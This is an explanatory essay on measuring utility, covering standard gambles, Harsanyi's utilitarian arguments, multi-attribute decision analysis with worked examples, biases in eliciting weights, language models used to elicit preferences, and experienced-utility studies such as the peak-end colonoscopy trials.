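The usual way to find someone's utilities is the *standard gamble*. Suppose Ann prefers a week by the sea to a week in the hills, and a week in the hills to a week at home. An interviewer assigns the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, then offers her a choice between the hills for certain and a gamble that gives her the sea with probability *p* and home otherwise.

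She takes the gamble when *p* is 0.9 or 0.8, and the hills when it is 0.5 or 0.6. At 0.7 she is indifferent, so the hills have a utility of 0.7.

Suppose the same questions give a week in the city a utility of 0.3. The interviewer can now predict what Ann thinks of a coin toss between the hills and the city. To her, the hills are as good as a 0.7 chance of the sea, and the city is as good as a 0.3 chance. The toss is therefore as good as a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 chance of the sea, the average of the two utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved more generally that if a person's preferences obey the axioms, there are numbers for the outcomes such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

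The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. If home is 20 and the sea is 70, the hills are 20 + 0.7 × 50 = 55 and the city is 35, and every prediction stays the same. Squaring the original numbers would keep their order but change the predictions. The hills would have a utility of 0.49, which implies that Ann would take the gamble when *p* was 0.5, but she refused it. Her choices therefore determine her utilities except for the zero and the unit, which gives an interval scale like Celsius.

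In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee tried to measure utilities this way in an experiment. They kept the probabilities of a bet fixed and looked for the prize at which a person was as likely to accept the bet as to refuse it. Economists disagreed about what such numbers meant. Lenfant describes how economists gradually stopped treating the numbers as measurements of anything in the mind and came to see them as tools for predicting choices.

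### Adding Ann's numbers to Ben's

A tool for predicting one person's choices needs no connection with anyone else's. Suppose standard gambles give these utilities for two options, A and B:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 |

Option A has the larger total. But Ben's utilities represent his choices equally well if they are all doubled, and then option B has the larger total, 1.2 to 1. Asking Ann and Ben about more gambles will not settle which scale to use for Ben, because whatever they choose will fit both.

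### The impartial observer

The economist John Harsanyi nevertheless thought that choices under risk could justify adding utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, describe him as running against the tide, since most theorists of social choice were still working with certain outcomes. He sketched his first argument in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). In its fuller modern form it has three premises:

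1. One option is morally better than another if a rational, sympathetic observer would prefer it when they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected.
2. The observer's preferences obey the axioms.
3. When the observer imagines being Ann, with her tastes and character, they rank the options as she does.

An option's value to the observer is then the average of its utilities for the people affected, all expressed on the observer's scale. If the number of people is fixed, the option with the highest average also has the highest total. John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to argue for making the worst-off people as well off as possible, but he did not let his observer use probabilities.

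Suppose the utilities in the table run from 0 for each person's worst possible outcome to 1 for their best. The observer has to place both ranges on one scale, and might put Ann's at 0.3 to 0.7 and Ben's at 0.1 to 0.9. Option A is then worth (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4. Option B puts Ben 0.6 of the way up his range, at 0.58, so it is worth (0.3 + 0.58)/2 = 0.44 and is better than A. If Ben's range ended at 0.5 instead, B would be worth 0.32 and A would be better.

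Nobody has to choose between becoming Ann and becoming Ben, so the observer needs some other basis for placing the ranges. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi argues that people's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience. He concludes that the same psychological laws must determine how much utility anyone with given traits would get in a given situation. We know little about these laws, so we will often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. He admits that it may be impossible to tell whether admirers of some esoteric art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. But he thinks such cases are rare, and that a mistaken judgment can still be meaningful.

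This is a reasonable reply to Robbins if the laws are about how satisfied people feel, but not if they are only about what people choose, because a law that perfectly predicted all of Ben's choices would fit both versions of his scale.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. Its premises, in a slightly strengthened modern version, are:

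1. What is better or worse for each person obeys the axioms.
2. What is morally better or worse also obeys them.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

Harsanyi's premises are about what people prefer rather than what is better for them, but the two are the same if wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers. From these premises he proved that moral value is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why the result is a sum.

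Set up a moral scale on which 0 means that Ann and Ben both get their worst outcomes and 1 means that both get their best. Let *w* be the moral value of Ann getting her best while Ben gets his worst, and *v* the value of the reverse. While Ben stays at his worst, only Ann's utility matters, so an outcome with utility *a* for her has a moral value of *w* × *a*. In the same way, an outcome with utility *b* for Ben has a moral value of *v* × *b* while Ann stays at her worst. Now compare two gambles on a coin:

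| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Ann gets *a*, Ben gets *b* | Both get their worst |
| Second gamble | Ann gets *a*, Ben gets his worst | Ann gets her worst, Ben gets *b* |

Both gambles give Ann an even chance of *a* and Ben an even chance of *b*, so by the third premise they are equally good. The first is worth half the moral value of Ann getting *a* and Ben getting *b* together. The second is worth half of *w* × *a* plus half of *v* × *b*. Therefore

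moral value = *w* × *a* + *v* × *b*

The theorem shows that weights exist but does not determine their values. If Ann's weight *w* and Ben's weight *v* are both a half, option A beats option B by 0.5 to 0.3. If Ann's weight is a third and Ben's is two thirds, B wins by 0.4 to 0.33. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. A further premise, that swapping two people's levels of wellbeing makes an outcome neither better nor worse, would give everyone the same scale. But to use it, one must already know when Ann is as well off as Ben.

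Someone who thinks equality is valuable in itself could reject the third premise. Suppose *a* and *b* leave Ann and Ben equally well off, and so do their worst outcomes. The first coin gamble then always leaves them equal, while the second always leaves one better off than the other. That person could therefore prefer the first gamble.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the independence axiom to moral judgments. If Ann and Ben have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben. The axioms then imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann, although many people would think the toss fairer. Harsanyi doubted that random choices make things fairer, and replied that the lottery of birth had already given everyone an equal chance of being anyone.

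### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether Harsanyi's conclusion was utilitarian at all. Suppose that wellbeing comes in definite amounts, and that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their wellbeing. Ann would then be indifferent between 4 units of wellbeing for certain and an even chance of 16 or 0, because both have an expected utility of 2. Now suppose one policy gives Ann 9 units and Ben none, while another gives them 4 each. The first produces more total wellbeing (9 units against 8), but the second produces more total utility (4 against 3), so it ranks higher on Harsanyi's sum with equal weights. Ranking policies this way is *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

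Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark had already argued, in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism* (1980), that Harsanyi's defences lead to different rankings, none of which is classical utilitarianism.

Harsanyi could not see what Sen was objecting to. He thought that if governments should maximise a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, refusing to call those utilities welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves concedes that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but thinks he had a good reason to. If one box is "twice as big" as another, it might have twice the width or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, people before 1944 could say that Ann was better off in one situation than in another, but "twice as large a gain in wellbeing" may have had no definite meaning. Harsanyi gave it one by using choices between gambles.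 On this view, the amounts of wellbeing in the square-root example have no definite meaning.

This is a good reply for someone who has no other way of measuring wellbeing, but it is less convincing to a hedonist who agrees with Edgeworth that pleasure already comes in amounts. Greaves allows that if "wellbeing" meant a count of distinguishable levels of happiness, it would be an open question whether choices between gambles gave the same numbers. She doubts it means this, because there is no reason why the number of levels between two states should match how much the difference between them matters.

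Another way to close the gap is to assume that a gamble is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected wellbeing. Equal gains in wellbeing then add equal amounts of utility, so the square-root example cannot arise. Broome, who named this assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis, finds it implausible at first sight, because it makes 10 units of wellbeing for certain no better than an even chance of 20 or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence: if everyone's utility has to depend on wellbeing in the same way, there is only one correct attitude to risk, and risk neutrality seems the least arbitrary. But this shows only that neutrality is simple, and a little caution could be just as correct for everyone.

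### Giving everyone the same range

Even if the numbers measure welfare, somebody has to choose how much weight each person's numbers get. A popular proposal is to give everyone's worst outcome a 0 and their best a 1, and then add the numbers across people. Economists call this *relative utilitarianism*. It needs no information beyond people's choices, but the results depend on which outcomes are included.

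Suppose Ann and Ben are sharing a meal. She prefers curry and he prefers pizza. If those are the only dishes, each gets a total of 1. Now add a third dish that one of them is allergic to. In each sum, Ann's score comes first:

| Third dish | Curry | Pizza | Third dish's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellfish (Ann is allergic) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Peanut noodles (Ben is allergic) | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

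With shellfish on the menu, Ann's preference for curry looks tiny compared with her dread of an allergic reaction, so they order pizza. With peanut noodles on the menu instead, Ben's preference for pizza looks tiny for the same reason, so they order curry. Neither has changed their mind about curry or pizza, and they would never have ordered the shellfish or the noodles.

Scaling each person's scores between the best and worst lives they could have, instead of between the items on a menu, would make the scores stable. But this would treat the distance between those lives as the same for everyone. Like Warke's scaling, it erases any difference in how strongly people feel. If Ann has a phobia that makes her worst possible life much worse than Ben's, all her everyday preferences count for less. One could defend equal ranges as a fair way to share influence, like giving everyone one vote, but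 then the total no longer measures welfare.

Others have looked for the common unit outside people's own choices. Health economists, for example, sometimes use the *person trade-off*, in which respondents say how many people would have to get a small benefit for it to be as good as one person getting a large one. If the answer is ten, the small benefit is worth a tenth of the large one. But this method assumes that benefits to different people add up, so it cannot show that they do. It also gives the same number to everyone who gets the same benefit, and that number comes from a moral judgment instead of a choice between gambles.

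## How do decision analysts put numbers on conflicting goals?

Decision analysts advise companies and governments on choices between conflicting goals, such as whether to build a power station that will supply cheap electricity but kill fish. They routinely ask people for their actual utilities, which theorists rarely need. In this section, utility means a number that represents one decision maker's preferences, including preferences between gambles.

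The statistician Howard Raiffa helped found the field. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls spending the summer of 1964 at RAND, an American research institute, criticising the methods used in its reports. He found that they often neglected competing objectives, and that whatever was easy to quantify displaced other considerations. In *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (1969), he proposed describing each alternative by a list of scores, one for each thing that matters. He and his student Ralph Keeney developed this into *multi-attribute utility theory*, and their 1976 book became the classic text. Raiffa had already tried a primitive version in 1957, when Harvard offered him a job. He and his wife compared it with Columbia on ten objectives, and Harvard won easily.

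### From objectives to a formula

*Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) divides the work into four steps: structuring the problem, estimating the probabilities of the possible outcomes, quantifying the decision maker's preferences, and comparing the alternatives. Keeney considered the third step the weakest. Other modellers already predicted consequences but usually left officials to weigh those consequences in their heads.

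To structure the problem, analysts list the objectives and choose an *attribute* for each, which is a scale showing how far an alternative achieves it. To measure fish protection, they might use the number of fish killed. They must still convert this number into a utility. Keeney's *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (1976) compares a plan that kills half the fish in a stream with one that has an even chance of killing all or none of them. The average loss is the same, but Keeney expects most people to prefer losing half for certain. A utility curve for fish can represent that preference.

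Six attributes with five levels each give 15,625 possible outcomes, far too many to ask about one by one. The analyst therefore tests whether the decision maker's preferences have a simpler structure. Suppose Fay has to choose a site for a town's bus depot and cares about its cost, its noise and its distance from the station. The analyst checks two conditions:

- *Preferential independence.* How much extra cost Fay would accept for less noise does not depend on the distance, and similarly for other pairs of attributes.
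- *Utility independence.* Fay's choices between gambles on cost do not depend on the levels of noise and distance, as long as these stay fixed. This would fail if she feared high costs more when many homes were affected, because the town would also have to pay for soundproofing.

If the conditions hold, Fay's utility function has one of two forms. The simpler one is additive:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

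Each uᵢ is a curve running from 0 for the worst level of an attribute to 1 for the best. Each kᵢ is a *scaling constant*, the utility of having the best level of that attribute and the worst level of all the others. In the additive form, the constants add up to 1. If they don't, the multiplicative form applies:

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ)

where the extra constant *k* has whatever value gives the best possible outcome a utility of 1. Either way, six attributes require only six curves and six scaling constants. Keeney thinks the two forms are often good approximations even when the conditions do not hold exactly.

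Fay's choice between two gambles shows which form to use. Suppose distance no longer matters, and a coin toss gives her either a cheap, quiet site or an expensive, noisy one. A second toss gives her either a cheap, noisy site or an expensive, quiet one. If she is indifferent between the tosses, the additive form applies. Harsanyi's theorem derives a sum from the same comparison, with people in place of attributes. Fay's constants add up to more than 1 if she prefers the second toss because it never leaves her with the worst of both, and to less than 1 if she prefers the first.

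### Choosing between two sites

Fay is choosing between Riverside, which would cost £27 million and disturb 400 homes, and Hilltop, which would cost £32 million and disturb 100. She scores cost from 0 at £40 million to 1 at £20 million, and noise from 0 at 500 homes disturbed to 1 at none.

To draw the cost curve, the analyst asks Fay what certain cost would be as good as an even chance of £20 million or £40 million. She says £32 million, so £32 million has a utility of 0.5. She then says that £27 million for certain is as good as an even chance of £20 million or £32 million, so £27 million has a utility of 0.75. She is neutral about risk for noise, so the noise curve is a straight line. Disturbing 400 homes has a utility of 0.2, and disturbing 100 has 0.8.

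Fay still has to weigh cost against noise. The analyst asks her to imagine a site that costs £40 million and disturbs 500 homes, and to choose which attribute she would move from its worst level to its best. Fay would cut the cost, so that swing gets 100 points. She thinks removing all the noise would be two thirds as valuable, so it gets about 67. Dividing each score by the total gives *swing weights* of 0.6 for cost and 0.4 for noise.

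The analyst can check these scaling constants with a version of the standard gamble. Fay chooses between a site with the lowest cost and the most noise, and a gamble that gives her the best level of both attributes with probability *p* and the worst level of both otherwise. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.6, the scaling constant for cost is 0.6. If the same question about noise gives 0.4, the constants add up to 1 and she can use the additive form.

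| | Riverside | Hilltop |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of cost | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Utility of noise | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total utility | 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.53 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 |

Hilltop has the higher total. The last task is *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the inputs to see whether the result changes. Suppose Hilltop has an even chance of costing £27 million or £40 million. Its expected utility for cost falls to 0.375 and its total to 0.545, which is still slightly higher than Riverside's. But Riverside has the higher total if the weight on cost is more than about 0.71.

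The choice of formula can also change which site ranks first. Suppose Fay sees little value in a cheap site that is noisy or a quiet site that is expensive. Her constants might then be 0.5 for cost and 0.1 for noise. For two attributes, the multiplicative form adds a third term to the weighted sum, here 0.4 × u₁ × u₂. Riverside gets 0.455 and Hilltop 0.49, so Hilltop wins. If she ignored the third term and kept cost five times as important as noise, Riverside would win by 0.66 to 0.55.

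### The Mexico City airport

Keeney and Raiffa's *Airport Development for Mexico City* describes the best-known application of the method. In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend a strategy for the capital's airports through the end of the century. The city had grown up around the existing airport, and the ministry wanted to replace it with a new one at Zumpango, about 40 kilometres to the north.

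Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville first modelled the effects of sending different kinds of aircraft, such as domestic, international and military ones, to different sites. They chose six attributes: cost, capacity, safety, access time, noise and social disruption. They assessed probabilities for the outcomes and elicited a utility function from the country's Director of Airports. A second model compared ways for the government to proceed and included less tangible factors such as political effects, prestige and flexibility to change course.

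The analysts advised the ministry to improve the existing airport before committing irrevocably to Zumpango. Keeney reports that the work greatly influenced the ministry's recommendations to the president, but that its effect on the final decision was unclear. The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition blocked the plan. The old airport kept growing, and by 2016 it could handle nearly 40 million passengers a year. A later government began building a $13 billion airport at another site, Texcoco, but the project was cancelled during construction.

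This history makes the cautious advice look good, but it is weak evidence for the utility function, because an adviser who simply distrusted irreversible projects might have recommended the same thing.

### Different questions, different numbers

Analysts can test a utility function by checking whether it predicts choices they did not use to build it. Keeney recounts that Douwe Yntema and Laura Klem tried this with twenty US Air Force pilots. They elicited each pilot's utilities for landing conditions, which varied in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The pilots then chose the better situation in each of forty pairs, and the researchers judged that the functions matched these choices satisfactorily.

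A stricter test is whether different ways of asking give the same utilities. Suppose Ann says that £40 for certain is as good to her as an even chance of £100 or nothing. The £40 is her *certainty equivalent* for that gamble, and its utility is 0.5. The analyst could also use a standard gamble to find her *probability equivalent*, the chance of £100 that is as good to her as £40 for certain. Her answers are consistent only if she says 50%. If she says 60%, the second method gives £40 a utility of 0.6.

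In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) ran four experiments of this kind. They asked each subject one type of question and later the matching question of the other type, in both orders and for both gains and losses. The two answers should match even if people distort probabilities, for example by treating a 50% chance as 40%, because the distortion would affect both answers equally. But according to Bleichrodt and colleagues' (2007) summary in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, the probability questions gave systematically higher utilities.

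Certainty equivalents also depend on the probability in the question. In *Lottery Equivalents*, McCord and de Neufville (1986) link this to people's special liking for certain outcomes, and recommend comparing gambles with other gambles rather than with sure amounts. They also warn against using one answer in the next question, as Fay's analyst did with the £32 million, because any error carries over and may grow.

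Not every study finds a difference between the formats. *Do Probability and Certainty Equivalent Techniques Lead to Inconsistent Results?* compared them using gambles on years of life and quality of life, and found no effect on average. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and an analyst usually works with one person's answers.

An attribute's weight should depend on how much that attribute varies among the options. If Fay rescales her attributes to run only between the two actual sites, the cost swing shrinks to £5 million, worth 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 on her old scale, and the noise swing shrinks to 300 homes, worth 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Noise should now have the larger weight, about 0.62, and Hilltop still wins. But if Fay keeps her weights of 0.6 for cost and 0.4 for noise because she feels that cost is more important, Riverside wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

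People make this mistake in experiments. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that subjects changed their weights too little. On an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment, the results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared swing weights with two other methods in two experiments. When people directly rated how important each attribute was, their weights did not respond to the range at all. Analysts therefore have good reason to ask about swings rather than importance.

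Some researchers have suggested that people who ignore the stated range are thinking of a more natural range of their own. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested whether weights based on these intuitive ranges were better and found that they were not.

The weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the attributes. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the same objectives at different levels of detail. An objective got more weight when it was split into more attributes. In a later experiment about regulating a lake and river system, researchers tried to prevent this bias with instruction and training. Most of the students avoided it, but almost all the local residents, who had a stake in the lake, still showed it.

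Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Suppose Fay's considered weights are 0.7 for cost and 0.3 for noise, but she moves only halfway to them from an equal split. With two attributes, she reports 0.6 and 0.4. If the analyst splits noise into day and night noise, she starts from one third for each attribute and gives the two kinds of noise a total of 0.48. Jacobi and Hobbs use this idea to estimate the bias and correct for it.

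Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that some earlier studies drew conclusions about individuals from group averages. Averages tend towards equal weights, so they can show a pattern that fits no individual. This weakens the early evidence, although almost all the residents in the lake experiment showed the bias.

Splitting can affect how people treat probabilities too. In a preregistered experiment with real payments, Guhling and Römeis (2026, *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*) divided one event in a gamble into smaller events. With a single split, the share of people choosing the option that did better in that event rose by about 19.5 percentage points, and further splits added less.

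### Building preferences instead of measuring them

Practitioners knew about such inconsistencies early on. Raiffa and his colleagues told experts to expect contradictions in their answers, deliberately asked questions both ways, and discussed any conflicts openly. When critics said it was wrong to build a logical structure on such poor data, the statistician Jimmy Savage replied, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void."

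After more than fifty years in the field, Phillips argues in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* that clients often have poorly formed preferences, or none, when they ask for help. On this view, the analyst helps them construct preferences, using a model that only needs to be good enough to settle what to do next.

Phillips's first published case involved a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The board had rejected a safer design for 11 months. Phillips interviewed the managers and built a decision tree, which favoured the new design. Board members disputed several of the probabilities and financial values, so he changed the figures on a portable computer during the meeting. The tree favoured the old product only if he made three of the changes together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new design without agreeing on the figures.

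This is a convincing defence of the method as a decision aid, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to measure utility. If Fay had no view about cost and noise before the interview, her weight of 0.6 does not measure anything that already existed, and another analyst might have led her to 0.75. Sensitivity analysis would show that the choice of site depends on this difference, but not which weight was right.

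### Language models as interviewers

Long interviews are tiring, so researchers have begun to use language models to elicit preferences. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) addresses choices among large sets of options, such as flight itineraries or final exam schedules. The person describes their goals in words, and a language model uses the description to select options. Earlier methods required people to compare many pairs of options. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the interview but has a model ask the questions.

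A verbal description usually leaves the weights unspecified. "Cheap, but not too noisy" fits a weight on cost of either 0.6 or 0.8, but Fay should choose Hilltop if the weight is 0.6 and Riverside if it is 0.8. A model that picks a site from such a description has to supply its own trade-off. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) aims to measure such trade-offs by having models choose between hotels. It infers from the choices how much a model would pay for each feature, compares the amounts with human figures, and examines whether simple changes to the prompt shift them.

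One can also directly compare a model's preferences with the user's. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) extracts a ranking of the alternatives from a model, including ties, and measures how well it matches the user's ranking. This check is useful, but it requires eliciting the user's ranking first, and people's answers can depend on how the interviewer asks the questions.

### Whose utilities?

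So far the utilities have all been Fay's, but she will not personally pay for the depot or hear the buses. If taxpayers pay for it and the neighbours hear the noise, her weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are also a judgment about how much one group's loss matters compared with the other's. Similarly, the Mexican study used the Director of Airports' utilities for noise and social disruption, not those of the people living near the runways. Keeney (1975), in *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, elicited a utility function with eleven attributes, including deaths, radioactive waste and the amount of electricity generated. Anyone who answers such questions is deciding on behalf of other people how to trade lives against electricity.

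Keeney suggests that analysts include everyone's preferences by eliciting a separate utility function for each affected group. The decision maker then treats the groups' utilities as attributes and sets the trade-offs between them. In a study of nuclear power sites on the New England coast, the analyst Jacques Gros obtained utility functions for environmentalists, electricity companies, regulators and local groups. He asked individuals who knew the groups' interests rather than surveying the groups.

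Suppose Fay does this, with utilities of 0.75 and 0.5 for the taxpayers and 0.2 and 0.8 for the neighbours. The sum is the same as before and still depends on her weights. As with Ann and Ben, the groups' choices between gambles do not show how to put their utilities on one scale, so Fay has to compare their gains and losses herself.

If nobody has the authority to set the weights, Keeney recommends comparing the groups' utility functions to see where they agree and look for new options they all like. The taxpayers and neighbours might both accept a third site, or a sound barrier at Riverside. This may well be the best way to settle the dispute, but it replaces the utilitarian sum with a negotiation, and the outcome can depend on who can hold out longer.

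## Can experience be measured moment by moment?

Ann's, Ben's and Fay's numbers all came from their choices. Choices show what people want, but a hedonist needs to know how things feel to them. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes a man whose choices don't show this. He has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

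The paper calls the weight an outcome has in a choice its *decision utility*, and the felt quality of the outcome its *experienced utility*. In this section, "utility" alone means experienced utility, which is pleasure minus pain.

Suppose Dora goes to a concert. Her *instant utility* is how pleasant or unpleasant she finds a moment of it. Her *remembered utility* is how good she later judges the whole evening to have been, and her *predicted utility* is how good she expected it to be. Her *decision utility* shows in her choices, such as how much she paid for the ticket. If she cared only about pleasure and had perfect foresight and memory, her choices would maximise her experienced utility.

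People do not predict their future feelings well. In two experiments, participants could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of having it repeatedly. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, give two reasons for such errors. People underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. When asked about life as a paraplegic, for example, they may imagine the tragedy of becoming one instead of the years that follow.

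### From moments to a total

Edgeworth had proposed to measure happiness as the area under a hedonimeter's trace. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) explain the idea of adding up over time with a course of painful daily injections. If each one hurts equally, nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections. *Back to Bentham?* sets out conditions under which such addition is correct:

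1. Adding a period that feels neither good nor bad does not change an episode's total utility.
2. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

The theory also ignores dates, so an hour at a given level counts the same today as in ten years. Given these conditions and some technical ones, Kahneman and colleagues prove that the better of two episodes is the one with the larger value of

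∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time *t*, and *v* is a function that never falls as instant utility rises and is zero at the neutral point. The order of the moments makes no difference. Only the time spent at each level counts.

The conditions require only that the readings show order and have a real zero, so the function *v* is needed. Comparing durations can determine the rest of the scale, as in Skyrms and Narens's method. Under a fourth condition, which can replace the third, raising instant utility by the same amount for the same length of time in two episodes never changes which is better. This makes *v* unnecessary, and the total is then the area under the record.

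Suppose Dora's dentist can finish a filling in 10 minutes at an instant utility of −8, or work more gently for 30 minutes at −3. Multiplying utility by minutes gives totals of −80 and −90, so she should choose the quick method. But if −8 is really four times as bad as −3, the quick method's total becomes −120 and the gentle one is better. The gentle method is also better if Dora misplaced the zero and every reading should be one point higher, which makes the totals −70 and −60.

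Kahneman and colleagues defend the zero by comparing pleasure with warmth. If someone puts each hand in a pail of warm water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold, even if one pail is warmer than the other. They think the neutral point is distinctive enough to match one person's feelings at different times, and even to support some comparisons between people. This is plausible, but a shared zero does not provide a shared unit. The readings also don't supply *v*. Somebody has to judge how many minutes of mild pain are as bad as ten minutes of severe pain, and people are bad at taking duration into account.

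### Choosing more pain

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes a study in which people read discomfort ratings supposedly made every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it contains the same discomfort plus five minutes more. If each rating stands for five minutes, the longer series totals 95 and the shorter one 75. However discomfort is scored, the longer episode cannot have a better total, because extra discomfort never improves a total.

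The judgments fit a different formula, the average of the worst moment and the last, which is 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter one. Psychologists call this pattern the *peak-end rule*, and the tendency to ignore how long an experience lasted *duration neglect*.

The researchers then tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. Thirty-two male students each held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter warmed the water to about 15 °C. The warmer water was still unpleasant, but average discomfort fell by 2.65 points on a scale from 0 to 14. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

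Twenty-two of the 32 participants chose the longer trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, since the longer trial ended better only for the first group. In a replication without live ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

Most of the students wrongly said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, which suggests they weren't simply making a reasonable choice of a better ending. When other people compared written records of a short and a long trial side by side, they almost always chose the one with less pain. The students seem to have compared their memories of the two trials and chosen the one they disliked less, without adding up the discomfort in each. Unpleasant noises produced the same result, with people preferring to repeat ten seconds at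 78 decibels followed by four seconds at 66 rather than the ten seconds alone.

### Colonoscopies

Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier found the same pattern in hospital patients in 1996. They studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 having shock-wave treatment for kidney stones. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain every minute. Their procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but duration had a correlation of only 0.03 with how bad they later said the procedure had been. The average of their peak pain and their pain at the end had a correlation of 0.67 with that later judgment.

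In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tried to use this finding to improve patients' memories of the procedure. They randomly assigned 682 patients to either an ordinary colonoscopy or one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which hurt less than moving it.

| | Ordinary | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
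| Pain in the final minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients remembered the extended procedure more favorably, but only by half a point. The difference in return rates could easily be due to chance, and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, reasons for the examination and abnormal findings. The extension was also so short on average that the trial provides little evidence about how much additional pain people would overlook.

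Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong pain in order to improve the memory of it. Suppose a doctor adds three minutes of pain rated 2, for a total of six extra point-minutes. A hedonist cannot count the patient's more favourable rating as a benefit in itself. But the extra pain would be justified if it spared the patient more than six point-minutes of later dread, or made them more likely to return for a test that might find a cancer.

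Later evidence supports duration neglect more clearly than any special role for peaks and ends. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's later evaluations. The average across all moments predicted those evaluations about as well, while duration had essentially no effect. In the colonoscopy trial, average pain predicted memory better than either peak or final pain alone. Even memories that matched the average perfectly would mislead a utilitarian, because people would remember ten minutes and an hour of the same pain as equally bad.

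*Back to Bentham?* suggests asking people separately for the average intensity and the duration, then multiplying the two. It also argues that people use pain scales in similar ways. For 53 colonoscopy patients, an observer rather than the patient estimated the pain, and the peak-end average of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. This shows that observers can often tell who is suffering more, but it does not establish a common unit. In the 2003 trial, women reported an average pain of 4.0 and men 3.3. The women may have felt more pain, or they may have used higher numbers for the same pain.

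### Sampling and reconstructing a day

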